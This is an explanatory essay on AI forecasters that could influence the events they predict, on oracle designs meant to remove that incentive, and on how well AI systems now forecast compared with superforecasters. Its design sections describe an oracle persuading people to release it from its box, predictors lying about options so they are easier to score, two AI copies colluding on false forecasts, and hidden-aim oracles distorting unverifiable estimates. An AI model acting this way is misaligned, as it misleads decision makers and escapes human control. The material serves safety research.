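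Some of these models learn to make extreme forecasts, which could be mistaken for steering events. After Turtel and colleagues trained a model with a standard method called GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Influence on the events can't be the cause, because they were already over. Turtel and colleagues attribute the extreme forecasts to a step that rescales the rewards.

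GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each difference from the average by the spread of the scores. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model samples two answers, "90%" and "100%". The second scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so the honest answer, "90%", scores better on average. But dividing by the spread makes the small gain and the large loss count equally, so training favors "100%", which scores better nine times out of ten. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

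The July 2025 paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* also warns that forecasts near 0% or 100% are a sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that resolved questions may already be in a model's initial training text, so the model could earn rewards by remembering answers. A forecasting model can have all of these serious faults without influencing anything.

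The live system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the risky case. At 20:00 each day, it gives a model a batch of questions that should resolve the next day, drawn from a set of about 500. The model searches the web and gives probabilities. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. The events are still open when the model makes its forecasts, so the forecasts could in principle influence them.

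In practice, the predictor has little opportunity to influence outcomes through its forecasts. The cycle stores the forecasts until it can score them and has no step that publishes them. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, and no forecast can change the temperature.

The scoring method would also weaken the incentive to steer outcomes if people did read the forecasts. Han and colleagues score all the model's answers to a question against the same outcome. Suppose the answers all give a bank run a 100% chance and together cause one. They all score well, so none beats the group's average by much, and GRPO reinforces none of them strongly. To reward steering more directly, a developer would have to publish different forecasts in comparable situations and score each against the outcome that followed it.

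None of these training studies reports a model that steered events through its forecasts. So far, researchers have derived the incentive from theorems and from simulations with invented reaction functions, but have not observed it in a trained forecasting model. Training on past events can't reveal it, because the two kinds of model behave identically on those events. A direct test would need people who act on a model's forecasts, and would compare each announced forecast with the model's own estimate of what will happen after people act on it.

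## Ways to obtain predictions without rewarding influence

A predictor can improve its score by influencing an event only if people learn its forecast and that score depends on what they do in response. One way to remove this incentive is to score the predictor only on forecasts that nobody has read.

### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their design a counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

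1. Someone asks the oracle a question, and it produces an answer.
2. Usually the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system erases the answer instead, so that no person ever sees it. An automatic judge keeps a copy, waits for the event, and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't affect the event. The scoring rule therefore makes honesty optimal again, and the best answer is the probability that the event happens when nobody reads the answer.

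Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape from its box, and knows an answer that would persuade people to release it. The oracle still has no reason to give that answer, because by the time anyone reads the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero.

The guarantee fails if the oracle can manipulate the automatic judge. The question must also be precise enough for the judge to score the answer without human help. The guarantee also depends on what people do after an answer is erased. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it must test the treatment even if the answer is erased before anyone reads it. It also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and predict what happens once people have read the second oracle's answer.

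The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on erased answers. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle must answer a hundred questions for each result it can learn from.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

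Heitzig's main objection to the design, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), is that anyone reading the answer knows that the condition "nobody reads this" is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. The size of the error depends on how people react. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has a 20% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle predicts 20%, but once depositors read that, the chance falls to 15.8% under the reaction function. In the Covid example, where the government imposes social distancing only if the forecast is above 50%, the oracle predicts that many infections are certain. The government reads this and imposes distancing, and there are few infections.

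That answer is useful as a warning, though it is a bad forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to staff next month instead needs to know what will happen after the government has read the forecast. The same paper proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the machine's planning model. People then never lose an answer, but they rely on that model to describe a world in which nobody reads the answers.

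Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no", so that it can't persuade anyone to release it. The oracle can still make self-fulfilling forecasts, such as naming the share likely to rise most this week.

### One forecast for each response

The hospital manager could instead ask for a conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each government policy. Climate scientists already publish such forecasts when they estimate future temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. In the Covid example, the forecaster would say that many infections are certain without distancing and that few will occur with it, and both statements stay correct whatever the government decides.

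Boeken and colleagues proved when this works. Draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects:

forecast → policy → infections

If the forecast can affect infections only through the policy, and nothing else affects both the policy and infections, the chance of many infections under a given policy doesn't depend on the forecast. Exactly one conditional forecast is then correct. Boeken and colleagues also proved that if the diagram contains any other connection that conditioning on the policy leaves open, some case that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast.

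One such connection is a direct effect. People who read an alarming forecast may stay at home before the government does anything.

Less obviously, the chance of many infections given distancing can also depend on the forecast when the policy and the infections have a common cause. Suppose the government imposes distancing if either the forecast or its own hospital reports are alarming. If it imposes distancing after a reassuring forecast, the hospital reports must have been alarming, so infections may be high even with distancing. If it does so after an alarming forecast, the hospital reports may have been fine, so many infections are less likely.

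A forecaster can fix both problems by adding conditions to the forecast, such as what the hospitals report and how many people stay at home. But ten yes-or-no conditions require 1,024 forecasts, one for each combination, and only the forecast whose conditions occur can be tested.

Making a forecast conditional hardly helps with a bank run. The forecast acts through depositors' decisions to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run if most depositors withdraw is 100% by definition. Conditional forecasts are most useful when one institution makes a clear decision after the forecast and before the outcome.

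### Lying about the option that nobody takes

Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for influence, because the forecaster can misreport the prospects of one option to make people choose another. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an example that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave in 2010. As a story, it might go like this. A company will run whichever of two advertising campaigns has the better forecast. Campaign A really has a 50% chance of success and campaign B a 25% chance. With the quadratic score, the forecaster's options include:

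| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Company runs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.500 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.625 |

The false forecast for A halves the company's chance of success. It also raises the forecaster's score, because B's result is easier to predict. Nobody can catch the lie by checking results, because the forecast for B is correct and the company never runs A.

Othman and Sandholm proved that this is a general problem when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can then guarantee both that honest forecasts earn the most and that the decision maker gets the best option.

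In a more worrying example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that maximises its accuracy forecasts 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the care, and 90% of these patients die. Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't help. The predictor correctly forecasts that 90% will die without the care, but falsely forecasts that even more will die with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the predictor's expected quadratic score is 0.82, compared with 0.68 for honest forecasts.

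Boeken and colleagues proved that even when conditioning removes the feedback from forecast to outcome, no ordinary proper scoring rule makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy for every way a forecast might affect people's choices. In the worst cases, honest forecasts lead people to the option that is harder to predict, and the forecaster does best by giving a false forecast even for the option people take.

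One known remedy is to choose at random some of the time. If the hospital gives every option some chance, and the scoring rule gives more weight to options the hospital rarely chooses, misrepresenting an option no longer raises the predictor's expected score. But the hospital would then have to deny some patients care that it thinks would save them. Hudson adds that if these random choices are very rare, training needs an enormous amount of data.

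Another remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. The forecaster then wants the company to run the better campaign. But someone has to specify in advance how good each outcome would be. The arrangement also gives the forecaster a stake in events, which the designers of oracles hoped to avoid.

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the forecaster's error. The lie about campaign A pays because B's result is more predictable, so they remove the part of the expected score that depends on predictability. Suppose n similar cases follow the same forecast f for the chosen option, and the event happens in a share s of them. The forecaster's penalty is

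(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The last term corrects for the chance variation in s. On average, the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, however predictable the event is. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering people towards an option that is easier to predict.

This method needs at least two comparable cases for each option that people take, so it could work for hospital patients but not for a single election. It also gives the forecaster no reason to be honest about options that nobody takes. In the advertising example, the false and honest reports both have an expected penalty of zero.

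### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's own remedy is to ask two or more predictors and score each on how much better it does than the others. A predictor's final score is its quadratic score minus the average of the others' quadratic scores, so the final scores always add up to zero. With two predictors, steering the company towards campaign B makes the result easier for both to predict, so both quadratic scores rise and the difference between them stays the same.

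The decision maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, she considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. Suppose both predictors give campaign A a 20% chance and B a 25% chance. The company runs B, and both predictors have a final score of zero. This shared lie is unstable, because either predictor can gain by changing its forecast for A to an honest 50%. The company then runs A, and the honest predictor expects a quadratic score of 0.50 and its rival 0.32, so it gains 0.18 and the rival loses 0.18.

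If a company believes the most favourable forecast, a predictor can get it to run B by overstating B's chance at 90%, but that predictor's expected score is then 0.845 below an honest rival's.

Hudson proved that in every Nash equilibrium between the predictors, the decision maker takes the option she would have chosen if she had known the true probabilities. The forecasts for that option are also honest. For the other options, the predictors have no incentive to lie, but small inaccuracies may remain.

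A stricter rule removes these inaccuracies by choosing an option on which the predictors disagree whenever one exists. The rule works only if the predictors make no mistakes, because any error in their forecasts, however small, makes the choice of option unrelated to what the decision maker wants.

The main theorem also makes the strong assumption that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one predictor knew much more than its rival about campaign B, it could expect to win points there, and would again have a reason to steer the company towards B. The theorem also assumes that the predictors' only goal is to score well. If two copies of an AI model both had the goal of getting the company to run B, they could give the same false prediction without either losing points.

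Hudson tested the method in a toy environment, where training with zero-sum scores made the predictors more accurate and the decisions better. It also removed manipulation that the models had already learned, and did so faster than training that only took away the reward for manipulation.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The methods described so far use a predictor that pursues a score, and are meant to make honesty the best way to get it. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that doesn't try to bring anything about. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines the plan for general readers, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the predictor's safety.

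The Scientist AI's training data would record who said what, because language models trained directly on people's writing may learn to imitate the writers' purposes. A flat-earth website's claims would appear as a record that the website made them in a certain year. From these records, the predictor learns to estimate which claims are true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some starting beliefs and all the records.

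Training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people read its answers. This rule also applies to the developers' choices, so they may not compare several versions after release and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, though companies usually improve products this way. They can add what happened after release to the records for a later predictor, but the current one doesn't learn from it.

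A useful predictor still has to understand the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore have it treat an announcement as an intervention, estimating the chance of a run if the system were made to announce 90%. This differs from the chance of a run given that the system *did* announce 90%, because a high forecast from a well-informed predictor is evidence that the bank is already in trouble. An announcement imposed from outside carries no such evidence, so it shows only the effect of the announcement itself. By making this estimate for many possible announcements, the predictor maps out the reaction function.

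A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, selects what to publish. It uses the predictor's answers to search for self-consistent forecasts, which for the bank are 10%, 60% and 90%. It then applies a written rule that outsiders can audit. For example, selecting the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of serious harm would probably give 10%. In the Covid example no forecast is self-consistent, so the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest to being so, 50%. Before publishing anything, the scaffold also queries the predictor for how much the announcement would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a set limit, the scaffold publishes no forecast.

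The whole system therefore still influences the bank, and may do so on purpose. But people wrote the rule it follows and can inspect that rule, whereas they might not notice a preference that a predictor picked up in training.

### What the safety theorem for the Scientist AI assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the scaffold's safety check, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. Their main theorem is

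chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All the predictors that random starting values could produce can be grouped by how far they are from the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

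The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes that such a limit C exists. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. They prove that the predictor is probably safe if both numbers are small enough, and argue informally that both are small.

Their argument about R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might gradually damage the mental health of 100 users while the predictor checks each of its replies for safety. For this to happen, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in neural networks are often far from independent.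 A predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make the same mistake in all 10,000 replies.

They argue that C is small because nothing in training points towards harm. They formalise this with a symmetry called consequence invariance, and prove that the Bayesian posterior has it. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor announces a chance of an upward step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. The predictor could therefore guide the number to 10 by giving high forecasts below 10 and low ones above it. Consequence invariance rules this out because the predictor has to treat 10 and −10 as mirror images, but it still allows the predictor to guide the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. It is also hard to check from outside whether a training process has the required symmetry.

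The argument also assumes that the records contain enough information to recognise the harm, that nobody selected them to steer the predictor, and that the ideal predictor's answers would be safe when many people use them over time. People have to specify which harm to prevent. The argument does not cover misuse, accidental errors caused by too little data or computing, or interactions between several such predictors.

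Nobody has yet specified a complete system. Bengio and colleagues state what converting raw text into records must achieve, but give no finished procedure. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to questions about hypothetical announcements "remains an open problem". The records show only what happened after the system published its forecast, not what a different forecast would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect events, and adding the results to the training data.

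### Reporting a range instead of a number

The Scientist AI still needs a rule for choosing between 10%, 60% and 90%. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any such choice, and proposes that an oracle report a set of probabilities instead. A rule fixed in advance determines the set, so the oracle doesn't choose between probabilities.

Readers may pick out part of the set and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires the set C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from announcing any part of it, including the empty part, which means giving no answer. If f(A) is the true probability after the oracle announces the set A, then

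C = { f(A) : A is a part of C }

Several sets may satisfy this equation. The oracle reports the smallest, called the least fixed point, which lies inside all the others. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that this set always exists. Unlike the proofs based on Brouwer's theorem, Heitzig's existence proof allows the reaction function to have jumps.

The rule is easier to apply if the oracle reports only unbroken ranges. For the bank with a 20% chance of a run when there is no forecast, it works as follows:

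1. Start with the chance if the oracle gives no answer, which is 20%.
2. Find the chance after an announcement of 20%, which is 15.8%.
3. Keep going in the same way. The next values are 12.9% and 11.3%, and they settle at 10%.
4. Report the whole range from the starting value to the final one, 10% to 20%.

If announcements have no effect, the first two steps give the same number, and the oracle reports an ordinary forecast.

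Heitzig proved that this shortcut is correct if the reaction function has no jumps, a higher forecast never lowers the true chance, and announcing a range never leads to a probability outside those that the single numbers in it would produce. The bank's function breaks the second condition only for forecasts below 1%, which the calculation never reaches. The third condition is a doubtful assumption about readers, because depositors might find "between 10% and 20%" more alarming than either number alone.

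Heitzig's own example does not meet this condition. The founder of a new company asks how likely it is to succeed, and a vague answer unsettles her. If the oracle may report any set, the smallest set is a block from 10% to about 26% plus scattered single values up to 40%, which would be hard to explain to her.

How wide the range is depends on where the calculation starts. For the bank, assuming that depositors meet the condition about ranges, the rule gives:

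| Chance of a run with no forecast | Reported range |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 10% |
| 20% | 10% to 20% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% |

A regulator who steps in whenever the chance of a run is at least 10% can act on any of the last three ranges, but one whose threshold is 30% can't tell from "10% to 59%" whether to step in. Near the 60% tipping point, a tiny error in the starting value also changes the whole answer.

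The rule leaves 90% out of the second range, though announcing 90% would make it come true. Heitzig's defense is that a reader who starts from 20% and keeps revising will never reach 90%. In an alternative version, the set must include every self-consistent forecast. The bank's range then runs from 10% to 90% for any starting value between those two, and is too wide to be of much use.

In the Covid example, many infections are certain without a forecast, but announcing a 100% chance of them lowers the chance to 0%. The oracle therefore has to report "0% to 100%", the widest possible range, which is correct but gives the government no information. A conditional forecast would be much more useful.

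Wide ranges may be more useful to a safety check than to a person who wants a forecast. Heitzig suggests that a check could compare the top of a range of possible harm with a set limit, then release the answer, withhold it, or refer the case to someone else.

The rule also leaves some opportunities for influence. People have to decide which version of it to use. The oracle still has to estimate how readers would react to numbers and ranges that it never announces. Nobody can check those estimates against outcomes, so an oracle with a hidden aim could distort them.

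### What each proposal gives up

The published tests of these ideas are small. Armstrong and O'Rourke used fictional companies, Hudson used a toy environment, Boeken and colleagues used synthetic data, and Heitzig worked through invented examples. The choice between the proposals therefore depends mostly on what a user can accept losing.

| Proposal | What the forecast describes | What it gives up |
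|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The chance of the event if nobody reads the answer | Accuracy once people have read it, and every erased answer |
| Conditional forecasts | The chance of the event under each possible response | A single overall probability, and any check on the responses that nobody chooses |
| Zero-sum competition | The same, from two or more rival predictors | The guarantee, if the predictors know different things or share an aim |
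| Scientist AI | A self-consistent probability that a written rule selects | Learning from the results of its own forecasts until the next predictor |
| Set-valued answers | Every probability that the answer itself could lead to | Precision, sometimes all of it |

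## How well AI systems forecast real events

To measure how far ahead forecasts about politics or a person's life are useful, researchers can collect predictions and compare them with what happens. Nobody can calculate a forecast horizon for either.

Forecasts can do badly because the outcome depends on events that nobody could have foreseen, because relevant information exists but isn't in the forecaster's data, or because the method fails to use information that the data contains. A more capable AI system could use better methods and perhaps collect better data, so only the first cause sets a limit that it can't overcome.

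### The evidence for a ceiling

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict people's lives from a large survey. The survey followed American children born around 2000, and by the time the children were nine it had 12,942 variables covering 4,242 families. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues describe the contest in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams this data, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and eviction. The teams then had to predict the outcomes for families whose results they hadn't seen.

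Even the best predictions were poor. Their squared errors were about 20% smaller than those from guessing the average for everybody when predicting grades and hardship, and about 5% smaller for the other four outcomes. The typical error was therefore only about 11% and 3% smaller, respectively. A simple model did almost as well as the winners with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and one measurement related to the outcome from when the child was nine.

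The teams used very different methods but made their large errors on the same families, so a better method would probably not have helped much. However, about 2,100 families is a small sample for nearly 13,000 variables. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Some of what had shaped the children's lives happened after age nine, when the forecasters' data ended, so they could not have seen it. Other influences were already present, but the survey hadn't asked about them. The contest therefore shows that predictions from that dataset could not be very accurate. Someone who knew the families better could have made more accurate predictions, but how much more accurate is unknown.

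Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They predicted how widely links would spread on Twitter, using a huge collection of posts with data on the content, the users and the success of each user's earlier posts. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network in which they knew everything. Predictions there could be much more accurate, but even slight uncertainty about a post's appeal greatly lowered the limit on accuracy. The simulation shows how a low limit could arise, but not that the real models had reached one, since they may still have lacked useful data.

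An earlier round of the online music market that Salganik and Duncan Watts used to test false rankings gives stronger evidence that some of the limit lies in events themselves. In 2006 they and Peter Dodds ran eight copies of the market with the same 48 songs. One song finished first in one copy and fortieth in another. Knowing everything about the song would not have been enough to forecast its rank, because the rank depended on which visitors came early and what they downloaded. But the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so a forecaster could still have made useful predictions.

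The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they are made. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that political experts in his earlier research did little better than chance when forecasting about five years ahead. From 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, mostly on questions between a month and a year ahead. They called their most accurate volunteers superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

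That fivefold difference shows that most of the ordinary forecasters' error at 60 days came from the forecasters themselves rather than from a limit on how well anyone could predict the events.

How far ahead people can forecast also depends on the question. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Specialists beat educated generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Weapons programmes take years and leave signs that a specialist can recognise. The five-year figure is an average over many kinds of question, and some kinds can be forecast further ahead.

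A small improvement over a simple model is also weaker evidence of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses forecasts of film attendance. An independent film might open on three screens and a Disney blockbuster on ten thousand, so a crude model that distinguishes the two already accounts for most of the variation in attendance. A better forecaster can only improve on predictions of the remaining variation. The post concludes that we shouldn't expect miracles, but that further ordinary gains are possible.

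### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already perform close to the best possible level in some fields. AI systems can far outperform people at chess, where human limitations hold performance back, but extra intelligence makes little difference where most of the error comes from chance.

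They name forecasting as one such field. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, as quoted by a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They expect this to hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools.

Under these terms, an AI system that beats an average member of the public or matches a team of experts doesn't refute the prediction. The prediction also has no end date, so it is a claim about where progress will stop.

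### ForecastBench

A fair test of forecasting has to keep the answers from the model. If researchers ask about past events, the model may have read the outcome in training or may find it in a web page updated later. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, where people bet on events or give probabilities for them. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics.

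The leaderboard uses a version of the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines the Brier Index as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the institute's index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. When the institute introduced the index, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%.

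A calibrated forecaster who is equally confident about every question and scores 70.6% is about 90% sure each time and wrong on 9.6% of questions. One who scores 67.9% is about 88% sure and wrong on 11.7%, which is about two more mistakes per hundred questions. That difference would matter to a hedge fund that makes thousands of bets, but it would be hard to notice in a single decision.

The record then changed quickly. In 2024, expert forecasters had clearly beaten the best language model. The later scores on market questions were:

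| Date in 2026 | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| April | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), which calculates that the AI's squared error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was among the first entries to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had matched superforecasters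 on dataset questions in May.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy or a modest lead for either side. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that people made once, in 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that 39 superforecasters made those forecasts in July 2024 and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. It also reports that their score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 this year, although no forecast changed. The scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool got harder, so only scores from the same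 date are comparable.

The two sets of forecasts also covered different lengths of time. The name of Cassi's entry and the date it joined the leaderboard suggest that it first made forecasts on 10 May 2026. If so, its questions had had at most three months to resolve by August, while the superforecasters' questions had had two years. The scoring adjusts for each question's difficulty, which should partly correct for this difference.

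Another problem, according to Dominus, is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer a market question. The institute's own simple models scored 51.5 without that price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they were shown, which is a little harsh because the calculation uses a price from ten days later, when traders knew more.

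Only Cassi and the superforecasters seem to have beaten even the later price, and neither result remains statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries. Both could see a price, so their scores measure how much they improved on other people's forecasts. It is harder to say how well Cassi's system would do on a question that no market had priced.

### Professionals against bots

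The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with human experts more directly, because both answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether the US government would still list Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records, and they answered 99 of the questions. It hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. Metaculus then selected ten bots by their results on the other questions, and combined the bots' forecasts into one and the professionals' forecasts into another.

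On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative average means the professionals, on the whole, gave more probability to what happened than the bots did. For scale, the last column below shows the probability a bot team with that score would give to an outcome if the professionals gave it 70%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
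|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The last row comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four tournaments but in neither of the last two. The bots seemed to make no progress for most of the first year, and then nearly the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might pass its professionals by mid-2027.

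Individually, the professionals still do better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining forecasts helps the bots only up to a point. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weak bots lowered its score.

In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight language models in two versions each, identical except that one did more reasoning before it answered. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs, so these models, at least, had not reached a ceiling where more computing stops helping. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 4.6 to 11.3 on a scale that compares each bot with the others.

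### The first cup won by an AI

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with a $5,000 prize pool. Entrants forecast the answers to new topical questions each week, according to Metaculus's (2026) description of a later season. The best AI system came third in the spring 2026 cup. An AI system won a cup for the first time on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

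The cup's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants do best by being closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can reread the news at any hour. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He says an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, but he calls the cup placings "exhibition results" because the human entrants are whoever chooses to take part.

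Rankings in an open contest are also easy to misread. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a simple Metaculus bot finished 33rd in the spring cup, in the top 3% of a field of 1,130 people. But it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

Some developers cite their profits as evidence that their systems forecast well. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in that market's history. That record is hard to interpret on its own, because the biggest winner among many gamblers always looks skilled, even if the win was luck. FutureSearch, another start-up, reported a gain of 6% on $100,000 since June, a smaller return that could also be luck.

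### Questions that the tests leave out

The tests cover weeks and months. The spring tournament's questions all resolved by the end of May, and a cup lasts about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, and nobody can score the answer until then. After five minutes, the system gave a 7% probability, with sensible reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, vaccines against them have failed for 50 years, and few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

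Few forecasts spanning several years have been checked, even those made by people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that superforecasters and subject experts answered in 2022 and whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well. Capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a comparable record. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better than AI for forecasts spanning years, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously, according to the Hindustan Times article.

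Forecasts of rare events are hard to score at any horizon. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 99 unlikely disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. If the disasters are independent, the chance of that result is 37% under the first set of forecasts and 91% under the second, so the result favours the second forecaster only weakly. A tournament with a few hundred questions can't settle who is right, even though the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters enormously for a disaster that would kill millions of people.

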